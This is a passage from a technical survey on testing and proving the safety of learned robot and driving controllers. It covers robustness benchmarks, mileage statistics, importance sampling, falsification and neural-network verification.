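Robot arms increasingly use vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) took ten such models that performed well on a simulated benchmark and changed seven aspects of the test one at a time. Some changes were large, such as moving the outside camera 15 to 75 degrees around the scene or up to twice as far away. The table gives success rates in per cent for four of the models.

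| Model | Original | Camera | Starting pose | Light | Background | Object layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97 | 60 | 37 | 86 | 92 | 77 |
| The same without a wrist camera | 95 | 17 | 44 | 68 | 93 | 72 |
| π₀ | 94 | 16 | 7 | 80 | 79 | 70 |
| UniVLA | 95 | 4 | 50 | 59 | 80 | 34 |

Moving the camera changes where a cup appears in the image, but the arm still has to reach to the same place on the table. A network trained from one viewpoint can treat the cup's position in the image as if it were its position on the table. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) describes a related weakness in networks that express every movement in fixed room coordinates, because similar actions require very different commands when the geometry changes. A changed starting pose also causes trouble, because demonstrations that all begin from nearly the same pose contain few examples of how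 to reach the object from elsewhere.

The wrist camera explains much of the models' tolerance to changes in lighting. When Fei and colleagues blacked out only the outside camera's picture, three models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of trials. When both pictures were black, the success rate was close to zero.

Further tests showed that some models relied on features that happened to accompany the right action in the training data. Adding unfamiliar objects to the scene reduced several models' performance only a little, but moving the target object reduced it much more, which suggests that they had learned where the object usually stood. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well without an instruction as with one. When the researchers changed an instruction from fetching the soup to fetching the tomato sauce, success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to carry out the original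 task. In training, the scene alone had been enough to determine the task, so the network could succeed without using the instruction.

Fei and colleagues also tested changes in pairs, with 2,000 trials for each pair. If two changes preserve 80% and 70% of the original success rate and their effects are independent, together they would preserve 56%. The measured success rates were consistently lower than such calculations predict. Results for single changes can therefore make a controller look more robust than it is.

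Later models have improved unevenly. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a model whose success rate drops by less than two percentage points with changes in light, background or image noise, but falls to 9.8% when the camera moves. The model in *ΔWAM* (2026) succeeds in 96% of trials with a changed starting pose, but in 61% with a moved camera and 58% with a changed layout. *RoboSeed* (2026) cautions that the categories differ in difficulty, so a higher score for light than for camera position doesn't prove that a model handles changes in light better in general.

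Fei and colleagues tested only learned models. A conventional arm controller that locates objects with a camera would also reach for the wrong place after someone moved the camera, but an engineer could measure the camera's new position and correct the controller's setting for it. The ten learned models have no such setting, so the usual repair is more training.

### New towns and weather

Codevilla and colleagues examined the same problem in driving several years earlier. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019), they trained networks on ten hours of simulated driving in one town and tested them there and in a second town with new weather. A run counted as a success if the car reached its goal in time without a significant collision. The table compares their best network with CAL and MT, two designs that are more modular and first extract intermediate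 information from the image. Each cell gives the success rate in the training conditions, then in the new ones.

| Traffic | Copied driving, camera to pedals | CAL | MT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% → 90% | 81% → 25% | 84% → 57% |
| Regular | 83% → 56% | 73% → 14% | 54% → 32% |
| Dense | 42% → 24% | 42% → 10% | 13% → 14% |

The modular designs generally lost more, so splitting the task into stages did not by itself protect them. But these designs also contain trained networks, so the result does not show how conventional control would compare.

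Some failures came from an accidental cue. The network received the car's current speed, and a stationary car in the recordings usually stayed stationary. If a car waits at a red light for 30 seconds and the data contain ten images per second, the rule "if stopped, stay stopped" is right for 299 of the 300 images. A network that has learned this rule stops at the light and fails to start again. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem. Bansal's team at Waymo had encountered a similar fault, in which past braking predicted further braking.

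The share of runs that failed in this way rose as the training recordings of ordinary driving grew from 2 to 100 hours, and most of the best results came from networks trained on 10 hours. Training the network to estimate the car's speed from the image as well helped it use visual cues and raised success in the empty new town from 66% to 90%. When Codevilla and colleagues repeated the training 12 times with different random seeds, success in dense traffic varied by up to 42%, so results from a single network are weak evidence about a training method.

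Some recent driving methods still perform poorly in towns they were not trained in. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) took three policies trained by reinforcement learning in one CARLA town and tested them in four others, where their average success rates were between 6% and 14%. The policy with the lowest success rate also had the lowest average collision speed, 4.9 km/h compared with about 11 km/h for the other two, so the ranking depends on whether one measures success or crash severity.

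### Familiar roads with one unfamiliar feature

A new town changes many things at once, which makes the cause of a failure hard to find. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), in *Fail2Drive*, built 100 pairs of short CARLA routes to isolate it. Both routes in a pair have the same road and traffic, but one contains an unfamiliar feature, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. Across seven learned driving models, the success rate fell by an average of 22.8% of its original value. These are the results for the four strongest and for a rule-based planner:

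| Planner | Familiar routes | Altered routes |
|---|---|---|
| HiP-AD (cameras) | 71% | 57% |
| SimLingo (camera) | 79% | 55% |
| TransFuser++ (camera and laser scanner) | 79% | 61% |
| PlanT 2.0 (exact object positions) | 85% | 58% |
| PDMLite-F2D (rules, simulator data) | 97% | 95% |

PlanT 2.0 shows that better perception would not solve the whole problem. The network received the true positions of objects and drove around familiar construction sites without fault. When the researchers removed the traffic cones but left the large warning sign blocking the lane, its score fell from 100 to zero. It also swerved around a mailbox on the centre line that was not in its way, apparently because a small object there resembled a cone. Cones had been present at every construction-site lane change in training, so the network had learned to change lanes in response to them rather than to a blocked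 lane.

The models did better when the correct response was to slow down. Animals and altered stop signs reduced a combined score for driving quality and success by only 7% on average, while scenes that called for rarely practised behaviour reduced it by 54%. In one of these scenes, a wall blocked the road, usually with a photograph of a road printed on it. All four models had scored close to 100 on the unaltered routes but scored zero here. Even TransFuser++ failed, although its laser scanner measures distance and isn't affected by a picture.

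The rule-based planner's loss was small, but Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended its rules to solve these same scenes, and it used privileged simulator data, as PDM-Lite had. Its result proves that the routes can be driven. A fair comparison with the learned models would require knowing how the original rules handled scenes their programmers had not foreseen, which this result does not show.

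### What randomization costs

Domain randomization makes a policy more robust to the variations represented in training, but it doesn't guarantee robustness to other variations, as the textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out.

A plant with one adjustable gain is enough to show both the benefit and the price. Let

xₖ₊₁ = 1.2xₖ + uₖ/m,

where x is the error, m is the load, and the controller applies uₖ = −Kxₖ. Each step multiplies the error by 1.2 − K/m. If the load is always 1, then K = 1.2 removes the error in a single step. If the load can be anything from 1 to 2, then K = 1.6 gives the best result in the worst case. The table shows the size of the error after one step, as a share of the original error.

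| Load | K = 1.2, chosen for a load of 1 | K = 1.6, chosen for loads from 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 51% | 109% |
| 1 | 0% | 40% |
| 2 | 60% | 40% |
| 4 | 90% | 80% |

The second controller is better at loads of 2 and 4, even though 4 lies outside its range, but it corrects errors more slowly at the normal load. At a load of 0.7 it makes the error grow, while the controller designed for a single load still works. Widening the range weakens correction further. With loads from 1 to 4, the best gain leaves 72% of the error at both ends of the range. RL usually optimises the average rather than the worst case, so it would produce a somewhat different gain, but the same trade-off applies.

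In this example, an engineer can calculate the loss of performance on the normal machine before building anything. Schoellig and colleagues caution that this loss is hard to predict for a network trained on many randomized quantities. A developer can measure it afterwards by training one network with randomization and another without it, then running both on the normal machine. That measurement is of little use for predicting the loss from a wider range of randomization.

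A network that also receives recent commands and readings can avoid part of this conflict. If a command moved the machine less than expected, the load is probably heavy, and the network can respond more strongly. It still has to learn this response from the loads in the simulator.

### Broader data and adaptation during use

Fei and colleagues added more than 20,000 successful simulated runs with varied scenes to the training data and continued training one of their models. Its success rate rose from 56% to 93% with a moved camera, but only from 22% to 30% with a changed starting pose. The same process generated the training and test scenes, so the experiment measured performance on new examples of familiar kinds of change. Collecting as many successful runs on a real arm would take far more work.

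Pretraining on large collections of images and text is another source of variety. *StarVLA-α* (2026) reports that a model that learned its movements only from the standard scenes still beat earlier models on the altered ones, and attributes this to the pretrained network. But SimLingo also builds on a pretrained vision-language model, and its success fell by 31% of its original value on the altered routes, the second-largest drop among the seven learned models.

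A controller can also adapt while it is running. In the MPC study with the two-joint arm, the controller compared each predicted movement with the actual one and became more cautious as the differences grew. In 50 paired trials, the average time to reach the goal fell from 101 to 26 steps, and the arm took a shorter path. Greater caution made the arm faster because the controller stopped committing to plans that looked good only under its inaccurate model.

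Improvements from learned adaptation can be smaller. *Cross-Platform Learnable Fuzzy Gain-Scheduled Proportional-Integral-Derivative Controller Tuning via Physics-Constrained Meta-Learning* (2025) used RL to adapt the gains of a PID controller. This reduced the error by 19% when the robot's physical parameters were uncertain and by 8% when its payload changed. The error after the payload change was still 62 degrees, which would be far too large for most uses.

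Adaptation also makes earlier tests less informative, because the controller in service is no longer exactly the one the engineers tested. A network that adjusts to ice may get worse on dry roads. Schoellig and colleagues say more work is needed on continual learning that avoids such forgetting, stays within computing limits and preserves guarantees.

### Changes nobody thought to impose

An experimenter can impose only changes that someone has thought of. *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) tested driving in unseen towns, but only in clear midday weather with no other traffic, and it limits its claims to those conditions. Gerstenecker and colleagues likewise accept that testing can never cover all rare situations.

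Even with a complete list of single changes, there would be too many combinations to test. Seven kinds of change form 21 pairs and 35 groups of three, and 20 kinds form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Varying the size of each change adds more. This matters in practice because, in the robot-arm results, pairs of changes did more harm than expected from the effects of each change alone.

The average drop also depends on how many scenes of each kind the experimenter includes. Gerstenecker and colleagues chose scenes to expose weaknesses, including some that are very rare on real roads, such as a wall with a road printed on it. To estimate failures on the road from the 22.8%, one would need to know how often each kind of scene occurs there, including floods, fog and scenes they did not test.

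## Estimating rare failures from mileage and simulation

A car on public roads meets fog, floods and odd drivers as often as they occur, so engineers don't have to guess how common each one is. But the worst failures are so rare that a test fleet may drive for years without one, and engineers then have to work out what they can conclude from their absence.

### Miles without a failure

The calculation that set limits on the drone's crash rate also works for miles. If a car fails with the same small probability p in every mile, independently of all other miles, the chance of N miles without a failure is very close to e^(−pN). The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

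e^(−pN) = 0.05, so p = 2.996/N ≈ 3/N.

By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as three per million miles after a million miles without a failure. It could also be far lower.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to road deaths. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years.

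The distance is much the same today. The US road-safety agency NHTSA estimates 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025 (*Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*), which gives a distance of 272 million miles. For the first quarter of 2026, it projects a rate of 0.99 (*Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats*, 2026), which gives 303 million miles.

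A car that is safer than human drivers can easily fail this test. If its true death rate were half the human rate of 2013, it would have only a 22% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death. At a tenth of the human rate, the chance would be 74%. After one death, the developer would need about 435 million miles in total to support the same claim.

Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distances for more demanding questions and for less serious events:

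| What the developer wants to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate below the human one, if it is truly 20% lower (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

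The distances in the second row are how far a fleet must drive to record enough events. Estimating a rate to within 20% requires about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 events, and at the fatality rate of human drivers, 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles. Injuries and ordinary crashes are common enough for a large fleet to measure, but they may not predict deaths, because a car could have few minor collisions and still fail badly at high speed.

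The same arithmetic applies to a conventional controller, but more evidence of other kinds is available for it. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, point out that machine learning rules out most of the established methods for gaining confidence in a design, so more of the safety argument must rely on testing in use.

### What old miles say about new software

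The rule of three assumes that p stays constant. Retraining the network changes its weights and may change its response to any situation, including ones the old network handled well. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) therefore accepts test miles as evidence for a reliability claim only if the car drove them with the same version of the software.

Few software versions stay in service long enough to accumulate 275 million miles. Waymo's crash reports from June 2025 to April 2026 involve three versions, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), which estimates that the cars drove about 116 million miles in that period. That is an average of less than 40 million miles per version.

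Discarding all the miles driven before an update would be too strict if the update was small. Zhao and colleagues used a cautious form of Bayesian statistics to calculate how much those miles should count. The engineer states only a few beliefs that she can defend, and the calculation uses the least favourable case that fits them. In their example, she is 90% confident before road testing that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers. She then needs 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as human drivers. If her initial confidence is only 10%, she needs 476 million.

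Suppose the car has completed the 69 million miles and the developer then updates it. The number of further miles depends on how sure the engineer is that the new version is no worse:

| Confidence that the update is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

A 1% doubt that the new version is no worse than the old one requires 19 million miles of driving. With 20% doubt, the new version needs more miles than the old one did, because the engineer's strong initial belief was about the old version. She claims only that the new one is probably no worse. In the least favourable case, the old version was almost perfect and the update made it worse, and the old version's clean record does not rule this out.

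Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, applied a similar method to unchanged software moving from winter to summer driving. The assessor was 90% confident that summer driving was no more dangerous than winter driving. A thousand winter scenarios without a failure then replaced only about 120 summer ones, and further winter scenarios helped less and less.

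Developers can try to design the car so that miles driven before the network is changed remain useful for estimating the failure rate afterward. Zhao and colleagues suggest that if a simple, conventional safety system catches most of the network's errors, the whole car's failure rate may stay roughly constant while the network changes. But this is an assumption, because a retrained network may make errors that the safety system misses.

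### Why plain simulation is no shortcut

Simulated crashes hurt nobody, and engineers can rerun every test after each update. But plain simulation draws scenarios at their normal frequency, so, like road testing, it seldom produces rare failures.

If each of n runs fails with probability p, the share of failed runs has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives a relative error of about 1/√(pn). For a relative error of 10%, pn must be 100, so

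n = 100/p.

The tester has to collect about 100 failures, however rare they are. If the controller fails once in a million runs, that takes about 100 million runs. At ten seconds a run, a single computer simulating in real time would need about 32 years.

Estimating the failure rate of even a much less reliable machine takes many runs. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) reports a controller for the Go2, a four-legged robot, that fails about 3.6 times in 10,000 runs. At that rate, it takes about 2,800 runs on average to observe one failure and about 280,000 to observe 100.

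Very fast simulators reduce the time needed to estimate rare failure rates, but the estimates still require a very large number of miles. GigaFlow, the self-play system, simulated a billion miles of driving in under ten days. If its drivers caused deaths as rarely as human drivers do, about 11 deaths would occur in those miles, enough to estimate the rate only to within about 30%. A simulator that also produces camera images needs more computation per mile.

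### Making failures frequent and correcting for it

Importance sampling gets more failures out of the same number of runs. Let P(x) be the probability that scenario x comes up in ordinary driving, and f(x) the chance that the controller fails in it. The failure rate is the sum of P(x)f(x) over all scenarios. The tester estimates it as follows:

1. Choose a second distribution Q in which dangerous scenarios are more common.
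2. Draw scenarios from Q and run the controller in each.
3. Give every failure the weight w = P(x)/Q(x), which is small if Q has made the scenario much more frequent.
4. Add up the weights of the failures and divide by the total number of runs.

The result is correct on average because Q cancels in Q(x) · P(x)/Q(x) · f(x) = P(x)f(x). This works only if Q gives nonzero probability to every scenario in which the controller can fail.

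For example, suppose a pedestrian steps into the road in one run out of 10,000, and the car hits 1% of these pedestrians. The failure rate is one in a million. The tester then makes a pedestrian step out in half of the runs and gives each of these runs the weight 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The car fails in one run out of 200, and multiplying by the weight gives 0.005 × 0.0002, which is again one in a million. The tester needs about 20,000 runs to see 100 failures, instead of the 100 million that plain simulation would need.

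This saving depends on knowing which conditions cause the failures. Suppose the car also fails in two runs per million for a reason unrelated to pedestrians, such as low sun hiding a white lorry. The true rate is then three in a million. Of the 20,000 runs, 10,000 have no pedestrian, and there is a 98% chance that none of these shows the second kind of failure. The tester then reports a rate of about one in a million with an error of 10%, when the true rate is three times as high. In the other 2% of cases, a single failure with a weight of about 2 raises the estimate to about 100 in a million. The estimate is still correct on average over many repeats of the whole test, but nobody repeats it often enough to benefit from this.

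The same thing can happen when a computer chooses Q automatically. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) tested several methods on a two-variable mathematical problem with three separate failure regions. One method missed the third region and gave a biased failure probability. The researchers could see the error because they had also run 100 million plain samples, but a tester of a real controller usually can't run that many.

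Importance sampling is also harder to use for long scenarios. If the tester changes the probabilities at every time step, the weight of a run is the product of its steps' weights. Suppose each step's weight is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal chance, so that the average is 1. The average squared weight, which largely determines the error of the estimate, is 1.25 after one step, about 9 after ten steps and about 5 billion after a hundred. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, note that this is why most importance-sampling tests of automated cars cover only short scenes with few other road users.

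### Searching for failures without estimating their rate

Engineers repairing a controller need examples of failures more than they need the failure rate. They can search for such examples with two families of methods.

Falsification treats the search for failures as an optimisation problem. The engineer turns the requirement into a number, called robustness, that measures how far a run is from violating it. If a car must stay at least 2 metres from every obstacle, robustness is the smallest distance during the run minus 2. A run with a smallest distance of 5 metres scores 3, and one with a smallest distance of 1.9 metres scores −0.1 and counts as a failure. The search changes the weather or the obstacles' positions to lower the score. Unlike a pass-or-fail result, the score shows whether the search is getting closer to a failure.

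Falsification methods differ in how they choose the next test. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to pick a promising input. The cross-entropy method repeatedly shifts its sampling towards inputs with low scores. Planning methods build up a run piece by piece, trying different disturbances from each point. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* proposes changing an existing test environment slightly at each step and re-simulating only the part of the run that the change affects. On a simulated obstacle-avoiding car with a neural-network controller, this method performed better than the alternatives it was compared with.

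Falsification may find a failure that is extremely unlikely to occur, whereas adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) explains that adaptive stress testing trains an adversary by reinforcement learning. At each step the adversary chooses a disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a turn by another aircraft. The simulator then computes the next state and signals whether a failure has occurred.

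In the usual form of the method, the adversary receives a reward of log p(xₜ) for each disturbance xₜ, where p(xₜ) is the disturbance's probability, and a large penalty if the run ends without a failure. Because adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, the most likely sequence of disturbances that causes a failure has the highest total. Suppose three slightly unusual turns, each with a probability of one in ten, lead to a collision. They score 3 × log 0.1 = −6.9. A single violent turn that also causes a collision but has a probability of one in 100,000 scores −11.5, so the adversary learns to choose the three turns. Lee and colleagues introduced the method on a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system, using it to search for the most likely paths to a mid-air collision.

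Neither method measures the failure rate, which is the total probability of all the sequences that lead to failure. If the most likely sequence has a probability of one in a billion, the rate is at least that high, but a million sequences with that probability would raise it to one in a thousand. A search that finds no failures is also weak evidence of safety. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) observes that common falsification methods usually cover only a limited part of the failure space.

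Testing a controller only on the tasks that look hardest is also not enough. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) warns that controllers trained by RL may pass these tasks and fail others. It recommends spreading the tests evenly over the possible inputs when nobody knows where the failures lie.

### Failures that random testing missed

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) measured how much these ideas help with controllers trained by reinforcement learning. One network drove a simulated car on randomly generated tracks and failed if the car hit a wall. Another had to keep a simulated humanoid standing from a random starting posture and failed if the humanoid fell.

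A typical trained humanoid fell once in 110,000 runs. Its developers would have needed over 300,000 random tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, more runs than they used to train it. A team that stopped earlier could easily have concluded that the controller never fell.

The tests recorded only success or failure, so no robustness score was available to guide a search. Uesato and colleagues instead trained a second network to predict failures from the starting conditions. The finished controller failed too seldom to provide enough examples, so they used records from earlier stages of its training, when it still failed often. To find a failure, their program drew many starting conditions at random, ran the controller only in the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the controller failed. They tested five controllers of each kind. The table gives the median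 number of runs:

| Task | Random search for one failure | Guided search for one failure | Random estimate of the rate | Importance-sampling estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The last two columns give the number of runs needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% probability. Uesato and colleagues used the predicted risk to choose Q for these estimates.

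Guided search needed 198 times fewer runs than random search to find a failure in driving, and 3,100 times fewer with the humanoid. For estimating the failure rate, the reductions were only 14-fold and 34-fold, because an estimate has to cover all the ways the controller fails, while a search can stop at the first failure. Time also fell by less than the number of runs in the search. With the humanoid, random search took 77 hours on average and guided search took 6 minutes, but training the predictor added 70 minutes, so the whole process was about 61 times faster.

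A simpler method was to rerun the controller from every starting condition that had caused a failure during training. This often helped, but it found no failures in one humanoid controller, which had learned to handle those starting postures but still fell from others.

Better estimates also make it easier to choose between controllers. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid controller saved during training. Under random testing, 36 of them never failed, so the test could not rank those 36. Importance sampling identified the weak ones quickly and led to a choice more than three times as reliable.

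The method assumes that the finished controller fails in ways similar to its earlier versions. If the last stage of training introduced a new kind of failure, the predictor would assign it a low risk, and the estimate would probably be too low. Methods that use other predictors have the same weakness. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) corrects its predictor with results from the controller under test, but notes that a poor initial predictor can still slow the process in complex systems.

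### The curse of rarity in training

Rare failures are hard to remove for the same reason they are hard to measure, which Liu and Feng call the curse of rarity. Most moments of driving contain almost no information about how to avoid a crash. During training, each of these moments adds noise to the estimated gradient, although their contributions cancel out on average.

Liu and Feng quantify the effect in terms of ρ, the share of samples that matter for safety. If the other samples contribute zero on average, and gradients are typically as large in ordinary moments as in critical ones, the variance of the gradient estimate is at least 1/ρ times what it would be if the learner ignored the ordinary samples. With ρ at one in a million, the learner needs at least a million times as much data to reach the same accuracy. The assumption about gradient size is most plausible at the start of training,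 when the weights are still random.

The problem gets worse as the controller improves. At one fall per 110,000 runs, another 300,000 training runs with Uesato's humanoid would produce about three falls, which would be the only direct evidence about the remaining weaknesses.

The obvious remedy is to train only on the moments that matter, but they are hard to identify. Liu and Feng explain that the data must include near misses as well as crashes, because the learner has to compare actions that avoided a crash with actions that didn't. A run that ends in a crash may also begin with a long stretch of ordinary driving, which should be left out.

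Rarity also makes it hard to build a program that recognises critical moments reliably. Suppose the program detects 99% of critical moments and raises a false alarm in 1% of ordinary ones. If one moment in a million is critical, only about one alarm in 10,000 is correct. In *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) try to overcome this problem by training such a program in several stages, each with a larger share of critical cases than the one before.

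Feng and others also applied learning to testing automated cars, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023). *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) lists their approach among those that can actively expose a car's failures.

Rare events also make conventional controllers hard to test, but designing these controllers depends less on data from such events. An engineer can write an emergency-braking rule from the physics of braking, without any crash data. But she has to foresee the situation, and the rule depends on perception, which in a modern car is usually done by a trained neural network.

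### From the simulated world to the road

Importance sampling can reduce the statistical error of an estimate to almost any level, but the result is still an estimate of the failure rate in the simulation. In the pedestrian example, the weights contain P(x), how often pedestrians step into the road. If the true frequency is three in 10,000 instead of the assumed one, the true failure rate is three times the estimate, and more runs would reduce the statistical error without correcting this one.

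The frequencies that matter most are the hardest to estimate. Liu and Feng point out that some dangerous behaviour by other road users has a probability of around one in a million, so a tiny absolute error in a model of that behaviour can be a large relative error. The simulator may also get the car's response wrong, for example if simulated tyres grip better than real ones or the simulated camera never faces a low sun. Searches for failures in simulation may find some that could not happen on a real road, and they cannot find any whose cause is missing from the simulator.

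Measuring the simulator's error would require knowing the true failure rate. If a simulation predicts one death per billion miles, confirming by the rule of three that the rate is no higher would take three billion miles without a death. Engineers can compare simulated and real rates of frequent events, such as hard braking or minor collisions, after far fewer miles. A large mismatch would show that the simulator is inaccurate, but a close match supports it only for those events, because fatal crashes may have different causes. Exhaustive proof covers every state instead of a sample, but it also needs a model of the car and its surroundings.

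## Proofs of safety and safeguards that override the network

To prove that a neural-network controller is safe, engineers need the network's weights, equations for the plant, and a way to track how the two interact over time. If that is too hard, they can instead prove that a separate safeguard will override the network in time.

### What a proof has to cover

Suppose an engineer proves that a network commands full braking whenever a wall is less than 30 metres away. At 100 km/h, the car from the earlier example needs 48 metres to stop, so it will still hit the wall at about 61 km/h. The proof is correct but covers only the network, and the car's safety also depends on its speed and brakes.

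*Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems* (Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues, 2018) combines the whole closed loop into a single equation, ẋ = f(x, h(g(x))), where ẋ is the rate at which the state x changes, f describes the plant, g the sensors and h the network. Because the equation has no free input, the starting state determines everything that follows, and the claim that the car never leaves its lane is either true or false. But a proof of that claim applies to f and g as the engineer wrote them, so if f leaves out tyre slip, the proof does not account for it.

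The deployed program must also compute the same function as the one in the proof. Tuncali and colleagues point out that two programs may treat exponentials or the network's weights slightly differently, and assume that the car's software matches their proof tool.

### How the cases multiply

Many networks use the ReLU (rectified linear unit), a step that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). Two such neurons are enough to build the copied controller from the one-dimensional example, which applies −0.7x between −1 and 1 and never pushes harder than 0.7:

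u = 0.7 − 0.7 · ReLU(x + 1) + 0.7 · ReLU(x − 1)

Each neuron is either off, with an output of zero, or on. That makes four combinations:

| First neuron | Second neuron | States | Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | x ≤ −1 | 0.7 |
| on | off | −1 < x ≤ 1 | −0.7x |
| on | on | x > 1 | −0.7 |
| off | on | none | – |

Within each combination the command is a straight line, which is easy to check. To prove that the command never exceeds 0.7, an engineer checks three lines and shows that the fourth combination cannot occur. But every extra neuron doubles the number of combinations, so a network with 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Most are impossible, like the fourth one above, but the tool still has to rule them out.

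Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has any input within given linear limits whose output also lies within given linear limits. An engineer can quickly check whether a proposed input meets these conditions, but no known method can quickly determine in every case whether such an input exists. A method that could would also lead to fast solutions for thousands of other problems that researchers have tried to solve quickly for decades.

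The reason is that ReLU networks can represent logical puzzles. If a, b and c are each 0 or 1, then 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. A network can add up many such conditions, so checking whether its output can ever equal the number of conditions means deciding whether the puzzle has a solution. The result concerns the hardest networks, so a particular controller may be much easier to check. The method of Katz and colleagues takes advantage of this by solving the linear part of the problem first and splitting a neuron into its two cases only when necessary.

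### Following every state at once

Reachability analysis extends the check from one command to the whole run by computing a set that contains every state the closed loop can enter from given starting states. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec et al., 2026) describes the usual procedure. The tool begins with a box of states, such as all distances from 50 to 60 metres combined with all speeds from 20 to 22 m/s. It bounds the commands the network can give in that box, and then the states the plant can pass through before the next command. This gives the starting set for the next step.

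If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the controller is safe for every step the tool has computed. If a new set lies entirely inside the previous one, all later sets will too, and the proof holds for unlimited time.

The tool has to overestimate the sets of states the system can reach, so that they cover every real run. A proof can therefore fail even when the controller is safe, because the overestimated sets may include unsafe states that the system never reaches. For sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with switching, exact reachability is undecidable, so no algorithm can determine in every case whether the system can reach an unsafe state.

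The two-neuron network shows how quickly the over-estimate can grow. With the plant x′ = 1.2x + u and a starting state between −1 and 1, the closed loop halves the state at every step. A simple tool bounds the two terms separately. It finds that 1.2x lies between −1.2 and 1.2 and the command between −0.7 and 0.7, so it puts the next state between −1.9 and 1.9. This allows for x = 1 combined with a command of 0.7, although the network outputs −0.7 there. The error feeds into the next step:

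| Step | Largest state in reality | Largest state according to the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.98 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 4.28 |

After three steps, the computed range extends past 3.5, beyond which a push of 0.7 can no longer bring the state back. The tool therefore fails to prove the loop safe, even though the loop actually settles quickly.

Splitting the range into 20 pieces of width 0.1 and bounding each one separately reduces the result after the first step from 1.9 to 0.57. This takes little computation with one state variable, but with six, the same division produces 64 million boxes. Better tools also track how the command depends on the state, so they do not combine values that cannot occur together.

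Boxes cause a further problem, called the wrapping effect, when the motion rotates. Suppose the plant rotates its state by 45 degrees at each step without changing its size. After one step, a square of states stands on its corner, and the smallest upright box around it has sides 1.41 times as long. After ten steps of rotating and boxing, the box's sides are 32 times their original length, although the true set has not grown.

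Tuncali and colleagues avoided following the sets step by step. They looked for a barrier certificate, which is a function B of the state that is

- zero or negative at every starting state,
- positive at every unsafe state, and
- falling along the system's motion wherever B = 0.

A run could reach an unsafe state only by crossing B = 0 while B was rising, which the last condition rules out. Their program simulates some runs, fits a quadratic function to them, and has a solver search for a state that breaks the conditions. If the solver finds one, the program simulates a run from that state, fits a new function and tries again. The search can end without a result.

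One proof shows that a simulated car moving at constant speed never leaves a safe region around a fixed path. The method worked for networks with a thousand neurons, but the car's state had only two variables, its distance from the path and its error in heading.

### A collision-avoidance system for drones

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, shows that a proof about a network can fall far short of a proof of safety. In each encounter with another aircraft, it selects one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. The designers scored each advisory in advance for a large grid of possible encounters and stored the scores in a table. Even a reduced version of the table took up about 2 gigabytes, a lot for an aircraft's certified computers.

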